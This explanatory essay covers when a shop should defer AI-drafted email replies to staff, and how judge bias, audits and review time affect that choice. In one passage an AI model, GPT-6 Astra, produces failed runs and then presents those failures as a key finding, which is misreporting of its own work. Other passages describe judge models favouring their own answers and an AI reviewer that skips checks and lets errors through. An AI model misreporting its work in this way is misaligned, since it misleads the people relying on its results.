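The main argument for graded scores is that pass-or-fail verdicts discard information. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score each answer on each criterion by how confident it was that the answer met it. They then checked whether the average scores ranked each group of answers by the number of criteria they truly met. The averages ranked 75.3% of groups entirely correctly. When they reduced each score to a yes or no, this fell to 31.4%, partly because ties counted as errors.

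A drawback of confidence scores is that equal weights no longer give criteria equal influence. Suppose a judge's average score for "promises the jug" is 0.95 when the reply does so and 0.05 when it doesn't, but its average scores for "friendly" are 0.70 for friendly replies and 0.50 for others. The jug criterion then changes the total 4.5 times as much. Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores and remove this imbalance, but the share of correctly ranked groups fell to 70.3%. Rescaling also magnifies the noise in scores for criteria that the judge can barely assess.

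Graded scores also provide more information to train on. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all criteria into one pass-or-fail unit, about two thirds of the groups of answers sampled during training received identical scores, so the model could learn nothing from those groups. A deferral rule trained on pass-or-fail labels has a similar problem whenever the model and the human both pass or both fail.

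A user may have no use for half an answer. If a shop's reply doesn't tell a customer who pays the postage, the customer will write again, and the shop will have to answer two emails instead of one. Half the correct dose of a medicine is not half as good as the full dose. But a long summary with one clumsy sentence is nearly as useful as a perfect one.

The right amount of partial credit also depends on who receives the draft. In a review-and-repair workflow, the formula already counts the benefit of a half-finished draft as a shorter repair time, so giving the draft partial credit as well would count that benefit twice.

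A sensible compromise is to store the verdict on each criterion, train on graded scores, and use required items or a pass mark to decide what a reply is worth to the customer. The evidence doesn't favour strict rules in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, partial credit for groups of criteria worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit (36.3 against 36.8).

### Handing over only the part that fails

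The shop can also use stored verdicts to see which part of a draft failed and defer only that part. Suppose the blender draft scores 0.70 because it omits the postage, and a complete reply would be worth $6 more. Writing a new reply from scratch costs $4, so the net gain is $2. If a staff member can read the email and the draft and add the missing line for $1.50, the net gain is $4.50. For a draft that scores 0.85, a complete reply would be worth only $3 more, so the draft is worth patching for $1.50 but not rewriting for $4.

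Rayan and Tewari, whose system can ask an expert for single tokens, apply the classification loss at each position j in a summary. The decision r_j depends on the article and the summary so far, and the total loss is the average over positions of

(1 − r_j) · 1{model's token not in the reference} + r_j · 1{expert's token not in the reference}

When the expert instead finishes the summary from a chosen point, the loss is 1 minus the ROUGE-1 score of the combined text, plus a penalty that grows with the number of tokens left to the expert.

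They tested both versions on XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries. A small model, t5-small, wrote summaries of up to 20 tokens, and the larger t5-base was the expert. They plotted the loss against the number of deferred tokens and compared the area under this curve with the area under the curve for random deferral.

| What the system defers | Improvement over random deferral |
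|---|---|
| Single tokens | 7.63% |
| Everything after one point | 2.35% |
| Whole summaries, seven methods | −0.27% to 0.35% |
| Best possible choice | 15.48% |

Deferring single tokens therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement, while choosing which whole summaries to defer was no better than chance. The 2.35% is much less certain because it varied by about 4 points between the five runs. All these figures also depend on word overlap, which gave the refusal to send a jug a score of 0.94.

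Larger units may be more practical. In *Rubric-Guided Process Reward for Stepwise Model Routing*, Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026) let a small model draft each step of a solution, and a router either keeps the step or has a larger model redo it. They train the router on whether the final answer is right, minus a penalty for the larger model's tokens, plus a rubric score for how well it chose the steps to hand over. On five mathematics and science benchmarks, this gave the best average accuracy of the methods they compared at three computing budgets. The rubric score is useful for training, but it should not count towards team utility, because well-chosen handovers benefit the user only through a better or cheaper answer.

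Partial deferral requires an expert who can continue a text that somebody else began. In Rayan and Tewari's route-planning test, the expert was a solver that needed about as much work to choose one city as to finish the whole route, so they tested only the version with a single handover. People have a similar limitation because they have to read the article and the unfinished summary before supplying even one word. Asking them for fewer words would therefore not reduce their work proportionally, although the summary experiment assumes it would. No people took part as experts.

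The staff member must also be able to fix the faulty part without rewriting the rest. A missing line about postage is easy to add. But if the jug is out of stock, the offer, the delivery date and perhaps the apology all have to change, and the staff member may as well write the reply from scratch.

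## Score the human's answer on the same scale

The shop has to score its staff's replies as well as the model's drafts, because the deferral rule depends on the difference between the two scores. Write h and m again for the chances that staff and the model produce a good reply. If a grader's estimate of h is off by u and its estimate of m is off by v, the gap it reports is

(h + u) − (m + v) = (h − m) + (u − v)

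Grading errors cancel out if they are the same for staff and the model, but if they differ, they move the boundary between the emails the shop keeps and those it defers, even if the grader is right on average. Suppose staff can answer a short email for $1, so c = 1/20 = 0.05, and a judge model scores staff 4 points too low and the model 4 points too high. The judge's average error is zero, but the shop will defer only where staff are more than 13 points better, instead of the correct 5.

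### Do judges favour text written by models?

Most of the evidence concerns judges that grade their own model's answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. To account for the quality of the answers, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced this by only about 0.1 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

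Using a more capable judge may not reduce self-preference bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models, and Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse.

Some of this apparent self-preference may be due to ignorance rather than favouritism. A judge that cannot solve a problem may accept a wrong answer no matter who wrote it, and when the judge's own model answers wrongly, it is mostly on problems the judge cannot solve. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by comparing each model with others of similar capability. The measured self-preference fell by 99% on average on a set of mathematics problems, but on MMLU it remained significant for seven of eleven models.

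Favouritism and ignorance both make the judge pass too many of the model's bad drafts. A judge from another model family should help with favouritism, but fixing ignorance needs a judge with better information or better checks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a faked 3D render that a judge could catch only by opening the project and inspecting its geometry, which requires software that AI judges cannot operate reliably.

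Ansari and colleagues' experiment included no human answers, so it doesn't show how a judge would score answers from the shop's staff. They describe a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which judges tended to prefer AI-written clinical answers to human ones. Length and wording seemed to explain most of the preference. In one test, long answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

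Labels can bias a model judge towards the human's answer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. People had written all the texts, but the researchers labelled them as the work of a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. Swapping the "human" and "language model" labels changed how often the judges chose the first text by 4 to 6 points for the answers and 16 to 22 points for the stories, always in favour of the supposed human. With only 100 pairs, the smaller shifts could be chance. The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels, so reading them would not have exposed the bias.

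Newer judges may be less sensitive to labels. Lukassen and colleagues told five 2026 judges that a famous model had written the worse answer, and this biased none of them, though the researchers didn't test a "human" label. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the Unfair Judge* that when judges score one answer at a time, unflattering cues, such as an attribution to GPT-2, tend to lower scores more than flattering cues raise them. The shop can avoid this problem by removing signatures and names from all replies before scoring.

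There is also evidence against a general preference for model-written text. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, studied judges that decide whether a document is relevant to a search query. A preliminary test found no evidence of bias when the documents were AI-generated. The judges did favour search systems that used language models to rank the documents, perhaps because ranking and judging are nearly the same task. The result for AI-generated documents is only weak reassurance for the shop, because relevance probably depends less on writing style than the quality of an email does. On balance, these studies suggest some bias towards model text, but its size varies so much between judges and tasks that the shop has to measure it on its own emails.

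### Correct the scores with an audit

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of good replies that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. The replies it passes are a mixture of good ones and bad ones:

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

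Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the shop needs an audit, for which it can extend its gold subset to include staff's replies. In this invented example, the judge is too lenient with fluent drafts and too strict with curt staff replies:

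| | Observed | Sensitivity | Specificity | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's drafts | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Staff's replies | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

For staff, the calculation is (0.79 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.69/0.75 = 0.92. The judge's scores put the model 4 points ahead, but after correction staff are 8 points ahead. Deferring costs the equivalent of 5 points, so a shop that can choose only between all staff and all model should choose staff. If it used the uncorrected scores, it would choose the model.

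The shop has to audit staff's replies and the model's drafts separately. If it audited only the drafts and used the judge's error rates on them to correct both pass rates, staff's corrected pass rate would be 0.79 and the model would appear 5 points ahead, which is worse than no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when comparing two small models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions. On the biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and 1.09 for the other's (a sum of 1 is no better than chance). Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

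Fiedler recommends comparing sensitivity + specificity − 1 between the two sources before using one correction for both, but warns that similar values are not enough to justify sharing one. In the shop's example, the value is 0.75 for both drafts and staff replies, yet a shared correction still gets the ranking wrong, so the shop should compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

The formula corrects averages, but training a deferral rule requires a score for each email, which the shop can calculate from the same audit. Of every 100 staff replies, the judge fails 21, and about 14 of those are good. Of every 100 drafts, it fails 17, and about 4 of those are good. The shop can score a failed staff reply as 0.66 and a failed draft as 0.25, and score a passing staff reply as 0.99 and a passing draft as 0.96. These scores average out to the true pass rates, but they depend on how common good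 replies are, so the shop should calculate them separately for each topic.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) develops a more general version for judges that compare two answers and report their confidence. The method adjusts the confidence to match people's preferences within many groups at once, such as pairs in which one answer comes from the judge's own model family. It reduced bias and improved the judges' predictions of preferences on five benchmarks. The theoretical guarantee is strongest for groups that the user names, so a shop could name "staff reply against model draft" as a group.

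### How many replies to audit

A small audit leaves the corrected pass rate very uncertain. Write p for the observed pass rate, t for the corrected one, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, n for the number of replies the judge graded, and G and B for the numbers of good and bad replies in the audit. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + t²·Se(1 − Se)/G + (1 − t)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/B ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

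Grading more replies with the judge shrinks only the first term. Correcting for a weaker judge increases the variance more because of the denominator, which multiplies the variance by 1.8 at 0.75 and by about 7 at 0.38, the better of the two values in Fiedler's biology example.

The shop could also use staff's grades alone, or combine them with the judge's. PPI++, a method Fiedler tests, starts with the pass rate that staff found in the audit. If the judge passed a larger share of the audited replies than of the rest, the audit sample was probably better than average, so the method lowers the estimate. The table shows 95% margins of error for the 8-point gap in the example, assuming the judge has graded 2,000 replies of each kind and staff have audited a random sample of each.

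| Audited replies of each kind | Correction formula | Staff's grades alone | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±16 points | ±13 points | ±10 points |
| 200 | ±9 points | ±6 points | ±5 points |
| 800 | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±3 points |

With the correction formula, 200 audited replies of each kind are too few to rule out that the model is as good as staff. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 audited answers bring the interval's full width below 10 points, but the corrected pass rate is zero, and cutting the interval off at zero makes it much shorter. Even 800 replies of each kind are barely enough to show that staff's advantage exceeds the 5-point cost of deferring.

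The correction formula does worse here than staff's grades alone, which come from the same audit. Lee and colleagues map out when each is more precise, and the formula is more precise only if the judge is fairly accurate. The formula's main advantage is that it still works when the share of good replies changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. If December's emails are harder than those in a spring audit, staff's spring grades no longer describe them, and PPI++ can be biased too. The formula can still correct December's scores. A new version of the small model may change the error rates, in which case the shop needs a new audit.

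The formula also works only if the audit represents both good and bad replies fairly. If the shop deliberately audits more of the replies the judge failed, it will underestimate the judge's sensitivity unless it weights those replies back to their normal share.

### Is the expert always right?

Many researchers, including Saketos and colleagues, assume that the human expert is always right, so they don't grade the expert's answers. This assumption gives the old rejection rule, "defer when m is below 1 − c", which defers too often whenever the expert is fallible.

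Suppose the shop can sort its emails by the chance that the model's draft is good. That chance is 0.97 for 30% of emails, 0.90 for 40%, 0.80 for 15% and 0.46 for the remaining 15%. The average is 0.84, as before. Staff are right 92% of the time in every group, and the judge's error rates are the same as in the audit.

| How the shop scores replies | Defers drafts below | Emails deferred | True pass rate minus deferral costs |
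|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncorrected | 0.72 | 15% | 0.902 |
| Judge, corrected | 0.87 | 30% | 0.912 |
| Corrected for drafts, staff always right | 0.95 | 70% | 0.900 |

If the shop assumes that staff are always right, their workload is more than double what it would be with the corrected scores, and the result is slightly worse. The shop would also expect this rule to score 0.956, so the mistake would look like an improvement until somebody graded the staff's replies.

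The assumption does little harm when the model is far worse than the person. For example, all three rules defer the emails for which the model has a 0.46 chance of writing a good draft. The assumption can also be true by definition. If the shop lets a manager decide which customers get a goodwill refund, the manager's decision is the right answer unless the owner disagrees.

For other tasks, the assumption is getting harder to defend. In the physics problems described earlier, a model's answers exposed mistakes in the experts' solutions. The research group Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, and later models have probably passed them. People are still well ahead on some other work. According to The Decoder, evaluators rated Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on only 16.1% of 240 freelance projects, which included architecture, animation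 and data analysis.

Whether the human or the model is the better choice can vary even within one job. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design studies better than a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better research questions. A research group that used one value of h for the whole job would defer too many study designs or too few choices of question.

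A strict rubric can also hide the assumption that the human's answer is perfect. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models against the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, and the best two averaged 65%. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The researchers reasonably treat 100% as the point at which Epoch can automate a task. But a deferral rule should compare the model's 65% with the average score of employees' actual work, which may also be below 100%.

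### When staff disagree

The correction formula also assumes that experts are right, since it treats the auditors' grades as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that graders agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. If auditors misjudge a random 5% of replies, the measured gap between staff and the model shrinks from 8 points to 7.2, which is tolerable.

Mistakes that writers and auditors share are worse. If the staff who write replies and the staff who audit them misunderstand the warranty in the same way, and the auditors therefore pass half of the bad staff replies, staff's corrected pass rate rises from 0.92 to 0.96. A larger audit won't fix this error. Auditors should check replies against the written policy, and should grade staff replies and model drafts mixed together, since they may otherwise grade their colleagues more leniently.

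Some disagreements are about what the shop wants. One auditor may accept a voucher for the cracked jug while another insists on a replacement. If the policy doesn't settle it, someone with authority should decide. Where opinions will always differ, such as on tone, the shop can score a reply by the share of auditors who would send it, because a majority vote treats a 2–1 split the same as a unanimous verdict.

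The shop should not use a panel's answers to estimate h if deferral sends the email to one person. If three people are each right 92% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. Comparing the model with that panel would overstate the benefit of deferring to one person by about 6 points.

### Emails that staff never answer

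Once a deferral system is running, staff answer only the emails it defers. The shop can generate a model draft for every email, but it has no staff replies to the emails that weren't deferred. Deferred emails are usually the hard ones, so how well staff answer them may not show how well they would answer the others.

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails a month and defers the 3,000 hard ones to staff, who answer 80% of them well. Staff would answer 95% of the other 7,000 well, but nobody knows this. If the model's accuracy on those 7,000 drops to 85%, the shop should start deferring them, because 0.95 − 0.05 is above 0.85. But if it assumes staff would answer only 80% of them well, it will keep sending the model's drafts. Auditing more of the existing replies to these emails wouldn't correct that assumption, since staff wrote none of them.

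The remedy is to defer a small random share of the emails that the rule would keep. At 2%, staff receive 140 extra emails a month, which cost at most $140 in staff time at $1 each. To estimate staff's average score over all emails, the shop divides each score by the chance that the system would defer that email, a method called inverse probability weighting:

average human score = (1/N) × sum over answered emails of (score / chance of deferral)

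Here N is the total number of emails. The chance is 1 for emails that the rule defers and 0.02 for the rest, so each random deferral represents 50 emails. If staff answer 2,400 of the 3,000 hard emails and 133 of the 140 random ones well, the estimate is (2,400 + 133/0.02)/10,000 = 90.5%. The unweighted average would be 80.7%, because hard emails make up nearly all of the sample.

From the 140 random emails, the shop can also estimate directly that staff answer about 95% of the easier emails well, give or take 4 points. If it splits those emails across five topics, the margin for each topic is about 8 points, so it may have to collect several months of data. It could instead raise the random share on topics where staff and the model seem closely matched, since those decisions are most likely to change. It must record each email's chance of being selected and never set that chance to zero.

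Old emails can also help because staff answered everything before the shop installed the model, so the archive covers both easy and hard emails. However, products, policies and staff may have changed since. For both old and new emails, staff's replies have to reflect the workflow that the shop is evaluating. For a take-over workflow, staff should not see the model's draft before they write. They also should not know which emails reached them at random, because they might take more or less care if they knew they were being tested.

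## Price the human's time

The shop's examples have used $4 for writing a reply and $1 for checking a draft. If staff cost $24 an hour, those are 10 minutes and 2.5 minutes. A real shop has to measure both, as well as the time it takes to repair a bad draft, which the review-and-repair formula counted as a full rewrite. With repairs split into patches and rewrites, the average time per email is

time = checking + share patched × patching time + share rewritten × writing time

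In the earlier review-and-repair example, staff rewrite 24 of every 100 drafts. Checking and rewriting take an average of 4.9 minutes per email, which costs $1.96. If staff can patch half of the 24 drafts in 2 minutes each, the average falls to 3.9 minutes, or $1.58.

### Clocks, memories and edit counts

The cheapest way to get these times is to ask people, but their answers can be very inaccurate. In a 2025 study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, experienced software developers took longer when they could use AI tools. Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages* that they misjudged the effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

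Logs are better, but someone has to decide when to stop timing. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers did short coding tasks with GitHub Copilot, then watched recordings of their sessions and labelled what they had been doing. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of their time, more than any other activity, and checking and editing together took 34.3%. Much of the checking happened after the programmer had accepted the suggestion. When programmers accepted code that they meant to check later, they had spent an average of 3.25 seconds on it, but including the later checking raised that to 15.21 seconds. Even when they checked code before accepting it, later checks raised the average from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds. A company that stops timing when someone clicks "use this draft" could therefore miss much of the work.

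The shop should also use the mean, because it pays for total hours. For the code that programmers checked later, the median time was 6.48 seconds, less than half the mean. Lijo reanalysed METR's 246 tasks and found that AI added 19% to the time for a typical task (the geometric mean) but 24% to total hours.

An average does not show which tasks to defer, though. Each METR developer did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long the same task would have taken the other way. According to Lijo, the data are consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. To decide which kinds of email to defer, the shop would need times for each kind with and without a draft.

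A third measure is edit distance, the number of changes between the draft and the final text. It doesn't require timing anyone, so the shop could calculate it for any past email where it kept both versions.

### Why edits and minutes differ

Researchers who study post-editing (correcting machine translations or other machine output) distinguish three kinds of effort. Technical effort is the number of edits, and cognitive effort is the thinking needed to find and fix problems. Temporal effort is the total time, which includes both and is what an employer pays for.

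In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) measured all of this time for grammar correction. Eight professional editors corrected three versions of 5,789 English sentences: the original and the outputs of two automatic correction tools. A different editor handled each version of a sentence. The editors averaged 31.16 seconds on an original sentence, and 26.82 and 27.46 seconds on the two tools' outputs, a saving of 12–14%. The tools date from 2019 and 2020, so newer ones might save more. The researchers discarded the roughly 2% of corrections that took over 250 seconds, which excludes breaks but may also exclude some of the hardest sentences.

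They then tried to predict the time from the number and type of edits and the length of the sentence. The best correlation was 0.565, so the predictions explained only about a third of the variation. Rewording and punctuation changes had the largest effects on time, and spelling corrections had much smaller ones. The researchers also found that deciding whether a sentence needed correction took significant time, so an editor who leaves a sentence unchanged has still spent time on it.

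In emails, too, the size of an edit can be a poor guide to how long it takes. Correcting a wrong refund amount changes one word, but the staff member may need five minutes to look up the order. Deleting two paragraphs of needless apology changes a hundred words and takes seconds. If the shop priced repairs by edit distance, it would underestimate the cost of correcting the refund and overestimate the cost of cutting the apology.

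Edit counts can even rise when the work takes less time. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations, most of them with likely errors highlighted. Those working into Italian changed 12–16% of the text with highlights and 5% without, but worked faster with them. Those working into Dutch changed about a third less text with highlights, but their speed barely changed.

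Only three translators worked with each type of highlight in each language, so these comparisons are rough. Speed depended more on the translator than on the highlights, and people who were fast in a warm-up task stayed fast. A shop should therefore time several staff members, each working both with and without drafts.

The translators' own impressions were also unreliable. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, and translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them than those without. Yet most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

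### 404 minutes to write, 109 to review

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark paper, has the best-known attempt to turn these times into a speed-up. The benchmark uses real work tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes per task on the 220 public tasks. They reported these times themselves, and other experts in the same occupation checked them. Reviewing a deliverable took 109 minutes, measured by software while experts graded each task for the first time.

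In the simplest workflow, an expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task again if the draft isn't good enough. If w is the share of drafts that pass,

expected time = model time + review + (1 − w) × redo

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and w was 39%. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which gives a speed-up of 404/360 = 1.12. If the review and redo time were left out, the calculated speed-up would be 90.

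The model saves time if the expected time is less than the redo time. Subtracting the redo time from both sides leaves model time + review < w × redo, or

w > (model time + review) / redo = 113.5/404 = 28%

The researchers also considered an expert who keeps asking for new drafts until one passes. The expected time is then 113.5/w, or 291 minutes for GPT-5, and the break-even win rate is the same.

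| Model | w | Speed-up, one draft | Speed-up, repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The calculation for repeated drafts treats every task as equally hard. If a model succeeds 78% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, w is still 39%, but an expert who keeps trying on the second half will never finish. Patwardhan and colleagues point out an error in the other direction, which is that the calculation ignores how experts would improve their prompts after a failure and get quicker at reviewing.

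Even the speed-up for one draft is probably too high for this workflow, because the models won less often on longer tasks. Suppose half of the tasks take 100 minutes with a win rate of 50%, and the other half take 708 minutes with a win rate of 28%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the long tasks now have to be redone more often than the short ones. The expected time rises to 393 minutes and the speed-up drops to 1.03.

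However, the formula includes the time spent reviewing the model's work but not the expert's. If a manager would also spend 109 minutes reviewing the expert's work, including any redone work, the speed-up rises to 1.20 and the break-even win rate falls to 22%. A business should count review as a cost of using the model only if nobody would review a reply written by staff.

A deferral rule can apply the break-even formula to each kind of task separately. If a reply takes 10 minutes to write and a model's draft takes 2.5 minutes to check, the shop saves staff time by providing drafts whenever more than 25% pass. But if a short reply takes only 3 minutes to write and its draft still takes 2.5 minutes to check, drafts save time only when more than 83% pass, so staff should write most short replies themselves even if the model is good at them.

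### A losing draft may be usable

Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the share of drafts that experts rated better than another expert's work, which is a much higher standard than being good enough to use. They asked other experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's losses. About 3% were catastrophic, such as insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis, and another 26% or so were bad enough to be unusable. In about 23% of cases, the new rater thought the model's work was better. The rest, nearly half, were acceptable but worse than the human's.

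If experts had used every draft except the bad and catastrophic ones, they would have redone only 0.61 × 0.29 = 18% of the tasks. The expected time would be 185 minutes and the speed-up 2.2 instead of 1.12. This is a rough estimate, since nobody rated whether the winning drafts were usable, and a second rater might have reversed some of those verdicts too. Accepting weaker drafts also lowers the value of the final work, which team utility should count. But which drafts experts accept clearly matters more here than the difference between GPT-5 and o3.

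The win rate is uncertain because two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automatic grader, whose judgments matched the experts' 66% of the time. The grader was based on GPT-5, and its judgments matched less often on answers from OpenAI's stronger models. If w were five percentage points lower, the speed-up would fall from 1.12 to 1.06.

These results are for 2025 models. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 has since matched industry experts on GDPval. The one-draft formula gives a speed-up of 1.28 at a w of 50% and 2.1 at 80%. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* covers newer models, but its Elo ratings measure models against each other and can't be converted into win rates against people. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first in June 2026 with a rating of 1890.

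Recorded times are more useful than a formula. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) reports them for experts who did the same GDPval tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 in a chat window. Including prompting, waiting, review and correction, these experts took on average about 23% less time than experts without AI, a speed-up of 1.3. The AI-assisted work also seems to have been better, because output from a third model, GLM 5.2, matched or beat it only about half as often as it matched or beat the unassisted work. However, different people did the tasks with and without AI, and a judge model compared the work, so any bias toward AI-written text could explain some of the difference in quality.

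### Time saved and errors missed

A reviewer can always save time by reading less carefully. Lijo therefore argues that any claim about saved time should come with a count of the errors that got through, and defines three quantities:

time saved = 1 − average time with AI / average time without AI

excess escaped defects = share of final work with a defect, with AI − the same share without AI

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task / excess escaped defects

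A defect is anything the task's owner would send back. Somebody has to count defects by auditing the finished work without knowing whether AI was involved. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, the break-even point is 18/0.03 = 600 minutes per defect, so the AI is worth using if a defect takes less than 10 hours to deal with later.

Lijo applies this to a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, the consultants took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% of them were right. With GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and 60% were right. They were 11.5 minutes faster but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so GPT-4 was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes.

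The shop can do the same calculation in dollars. In the earlier comparison of workflows, review-and-repair cost $2.04 less per email than having staff write everything, but let through 2.2 more bad replies per hundred. It is therefore better as long as each extra bad reply costs the shop less than about $93. With V and L at $10 each, a bad reply costs $20, so review-and-repair is better. If L were $100 instead, a bad reply would cost $110, and staff should write the replies.

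### A ceiling on the speed-up

However good a model gets, a workflow that reviews every draft takes at least as long as the model and the review, which limits the speed-up. Using GDPval's numbers for GPT-5, Lijo puts this limit at 404/113.5 = 3.6. If repairing a failed draft takes anywhere from no time to as long as redoing the task, the speed-up from one draft is between 1.12 and 3.6. Zeinali and colleagues' data imply a speed-up of 1.3, near the bottom of that range, although their experts used newer models and a different workflow.

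The ceiling depends on the 109-minute review time. GDPval's graders had to read an unfamiliar request and compare at least two pieces of work, so an expert who already knows the task might review a single draft much faster. If review took half as long, the ceiling would be 6.8 and the break-even win rate 15%. But signing off a draft could well take longer than grading, because the expert has to look for every serious error, while a grader only has to choose the better piece of work.

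### How long should a reviewer check?

Lijo also models how much checking is worthwhile. A draft contains an error with probability q, and if there is one, the reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it. After V minutes of checking, the chance of having found it is 1 − e^(−V/κ). An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair, and one they miss costs c minutes later. The reviewer should choose V to minimise

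V + q·[R·(1 − e^(−V/κ)) + c·e^(−V/κ)]

Another minute of checking reduces the expected later cost by q·(c − R)·e^(−V/κ)/κ minutes. The reviewer should stop when this falls to one minute, which gives

V = κ·ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking | Errors caught | Final work with an error |
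|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

When the model's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the reviewer saves 17 minutes per draft, but the customer sees no improvement. The share of bad drafts the reviewer catches, d in the review-and-repair formula, also falls from 97% to 15%, because the reviewer sensibly spends less time on each draft. The shop therefore has to measure d again whenever it changes the model.

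Reviewers who trust a model too much look efficient. If the true error rate is 10% and a reviewer believes it is 1%, they will check for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and send out errors in 8.5% of cases. When the later consequences of those errors are included, the reviewer loses 33.5 minutes per draft. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses only 7 minutes, so overestimating it is safer than underestimating it.

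The exact formula depends on its assumptions. It assumes at most one error per draft, and when Lijo tried other curves for how quickly people find errors, checking time no longer followed the logarithm. A reviewer also can't read a long report in 0.8 minutes. The conclusion about trust is more robust, because underestimating the error rate never leads a reviewer to check more or miss fewer errors, whatever the curve.

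To safely stop checking, the shop needs good evidence that the error rate is below q†. That takes about 3/q† audited drafts with no errors, or 352 in this example.

### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Another model drafted short briefs, each with nine financial figures from company filings, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up each figure. It was prompted to count a lookup as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

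When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews it checked either nothing or everything, whereas the formula implies a gradual increase. In another test, 30% of the drafts had an error. Given the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the prompt's time values, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to errors. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

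The result matters when one model checks another's drafts, since the error rate in the prompt can determine whether the reviewer checks anything. It is not evidence about people. Lijo tested one reviewer model on one kind of task, with the costs written into the prompt and errors planted by hand. In a separate comparison with no planted errors, having a cheap model draft the brief and then reviewing it cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write it, and took 3.2 times as long. Neither method let any errors through, so the extra spending did not improve accuracy.

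### Costs that wages miss

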